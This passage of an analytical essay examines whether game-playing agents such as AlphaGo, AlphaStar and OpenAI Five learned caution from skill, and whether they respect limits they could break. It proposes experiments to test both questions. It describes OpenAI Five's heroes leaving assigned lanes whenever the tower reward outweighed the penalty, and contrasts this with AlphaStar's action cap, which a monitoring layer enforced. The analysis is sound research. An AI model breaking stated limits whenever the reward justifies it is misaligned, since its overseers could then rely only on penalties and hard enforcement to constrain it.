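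The goal of maximising the chance of winning instead of the margin can also make a program look desperate when it is behind. After Lee Sedol turned the fourth game of the 2016 match in his favour, AlphaGo began to make threats that he could easily answer, which lost points or removed later opportunities. The programmer Anders Kierulf describes these moves in *Wishful Thinking* and connects them to that goal.

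AlphaStar, like AlphaGo, earned the same reward for a narrow win as for a crushing one. Once a win was nearly certain, that reward would have barely favored one sensible action over another. The penalty for departing from human play would still have applied in training, so AlphaStar may have played most like a human in those situations, though nobody has reported whether it did. OpenAI Five had more incentive to keep pressing, because it still earned some reward for gold and towers when the game was effectively decided.

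### Did skill make the agents careful?

The agents may have become more careful because they became better players. Early on, OpenAI Five took fights that left it unable to recover, and agents in AlphaStar's league often tried rushes that failed against a prepared opponent. Stronger agents did less of both. This didn't require a separate goal of moderation. An agent that maximises only its chance of winning still has good reason to protect its heroes or army, because it needs them to defend its towers or base.

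Caution learned in this way also has an advantage over a fixed rule because it can depend on the situation. A rule against attacking with wounded heroes would have prevented good attacks as well as bad ones, but OpenAI Five apparently learned to tell many of them apart. DeepMind's *Innovations of AlphaGo* similarly credits AlphaGo with a "keen sense of risk and reward" in exchanges with a guaranteed loss and an uncertain benefit. On this view, recklessness is a sign of poor play, and more training should reduce it.

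The opposing view is that the agents had nothing to protect in these games except the result. A destroyed building doesn't matter after the match, and there are no bystanders to hurt. Whatever harms one side helps the other, so an agent never had a reason to limit the damage it did to its opponent. Apart from the result, only the developers' reward table and the human data could make an agent careful. Training would have tended to remove a habit of sparing enemies if it reduced the chance of winning even slightly, and would not have encouraged the habit if it made no difference.

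Both views can explain the published games. OpenAI Five's retreats when behind show that it judged its own chances well, but not what it would have done if an attack had been safe for its own side and harmful to someone else.

An experiment could test whether skill makes agents careful in general or only improves their judgement about winning. Developers could place a neutral village on the shortest route to the enemy in a StarCraft II map, and destroying it would not affect the result. They would have to train the agents without human replays, since people might avoid the village for their own reasons and the agents could copy them. If skill makes agents careful in general, stronger agents should destroy the village less often. If it only improves their judgement about winning, they should destroy the village whenever that saves time.

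The Go programs suggest that the agents would not spare something that had no effect on winning. AlphaGo's successors stopped giving away points when their developers gave them a reason to keep those points, and the published results of OpenAI Five and AlphaStar show no sign of concern for anything outside the agents' rewards. There is enough evidence to attribute much of the agents' caution to better judgement, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that skill alone would make them careful about things that don't affect winning.

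### Limits an agent can break

AlphaStar's action cap can't show whether the agent would respect a limit, because the monitoring layer made the cap impossible to exceed. An agent respects a limit only if it has information about the limit, could exceed it, and stays within it anyway. Vinyals and colleagues say the cap created an "action economy" in which AlphaStar had to prioritise. AlphaStar learned to use its scarce actions well.

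During training, both agents received guidance they could depart from, though neither could read a written rule. AlphaStar was often given a build order from a human game and sometimes earned extra reward for following it. OpenAI Five's heroes received their assigned lanes as part of their observations and lost reward for leaving those lanes.

Heroes could leave their assigned lanes, but the lane penalty took 0.15 from their reward for each second away. Taking a first tower was worth 2.25, so, ignoring how heroes shared rewards, a hero whose help was needed to take it gained from leaving if the trip took less than 15 seconds. A much higher penalty would have kept the heroes in their lanes, but only because leaving would have lost them more reward than it gained. Berner and colleagues did not report how often the heroes ignored their assignments.

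To test whether an agent like AlphaStar could learn to respect a cap, researchers could remove the monitoring layer, show the agent the cap as a number, and penalise it in training for going over. The number would have to change from game to game, or the agent could learn one fixed pace. They could then test it with caps it had never seen, in battles that it could win only by acting faster than the cap allowed. An agent that kept to the new caps would have learned to follow a stated limit even when that meant losing. It would have learned this from the penalty, however, so the test would not show that playing to win produces such behaviour.
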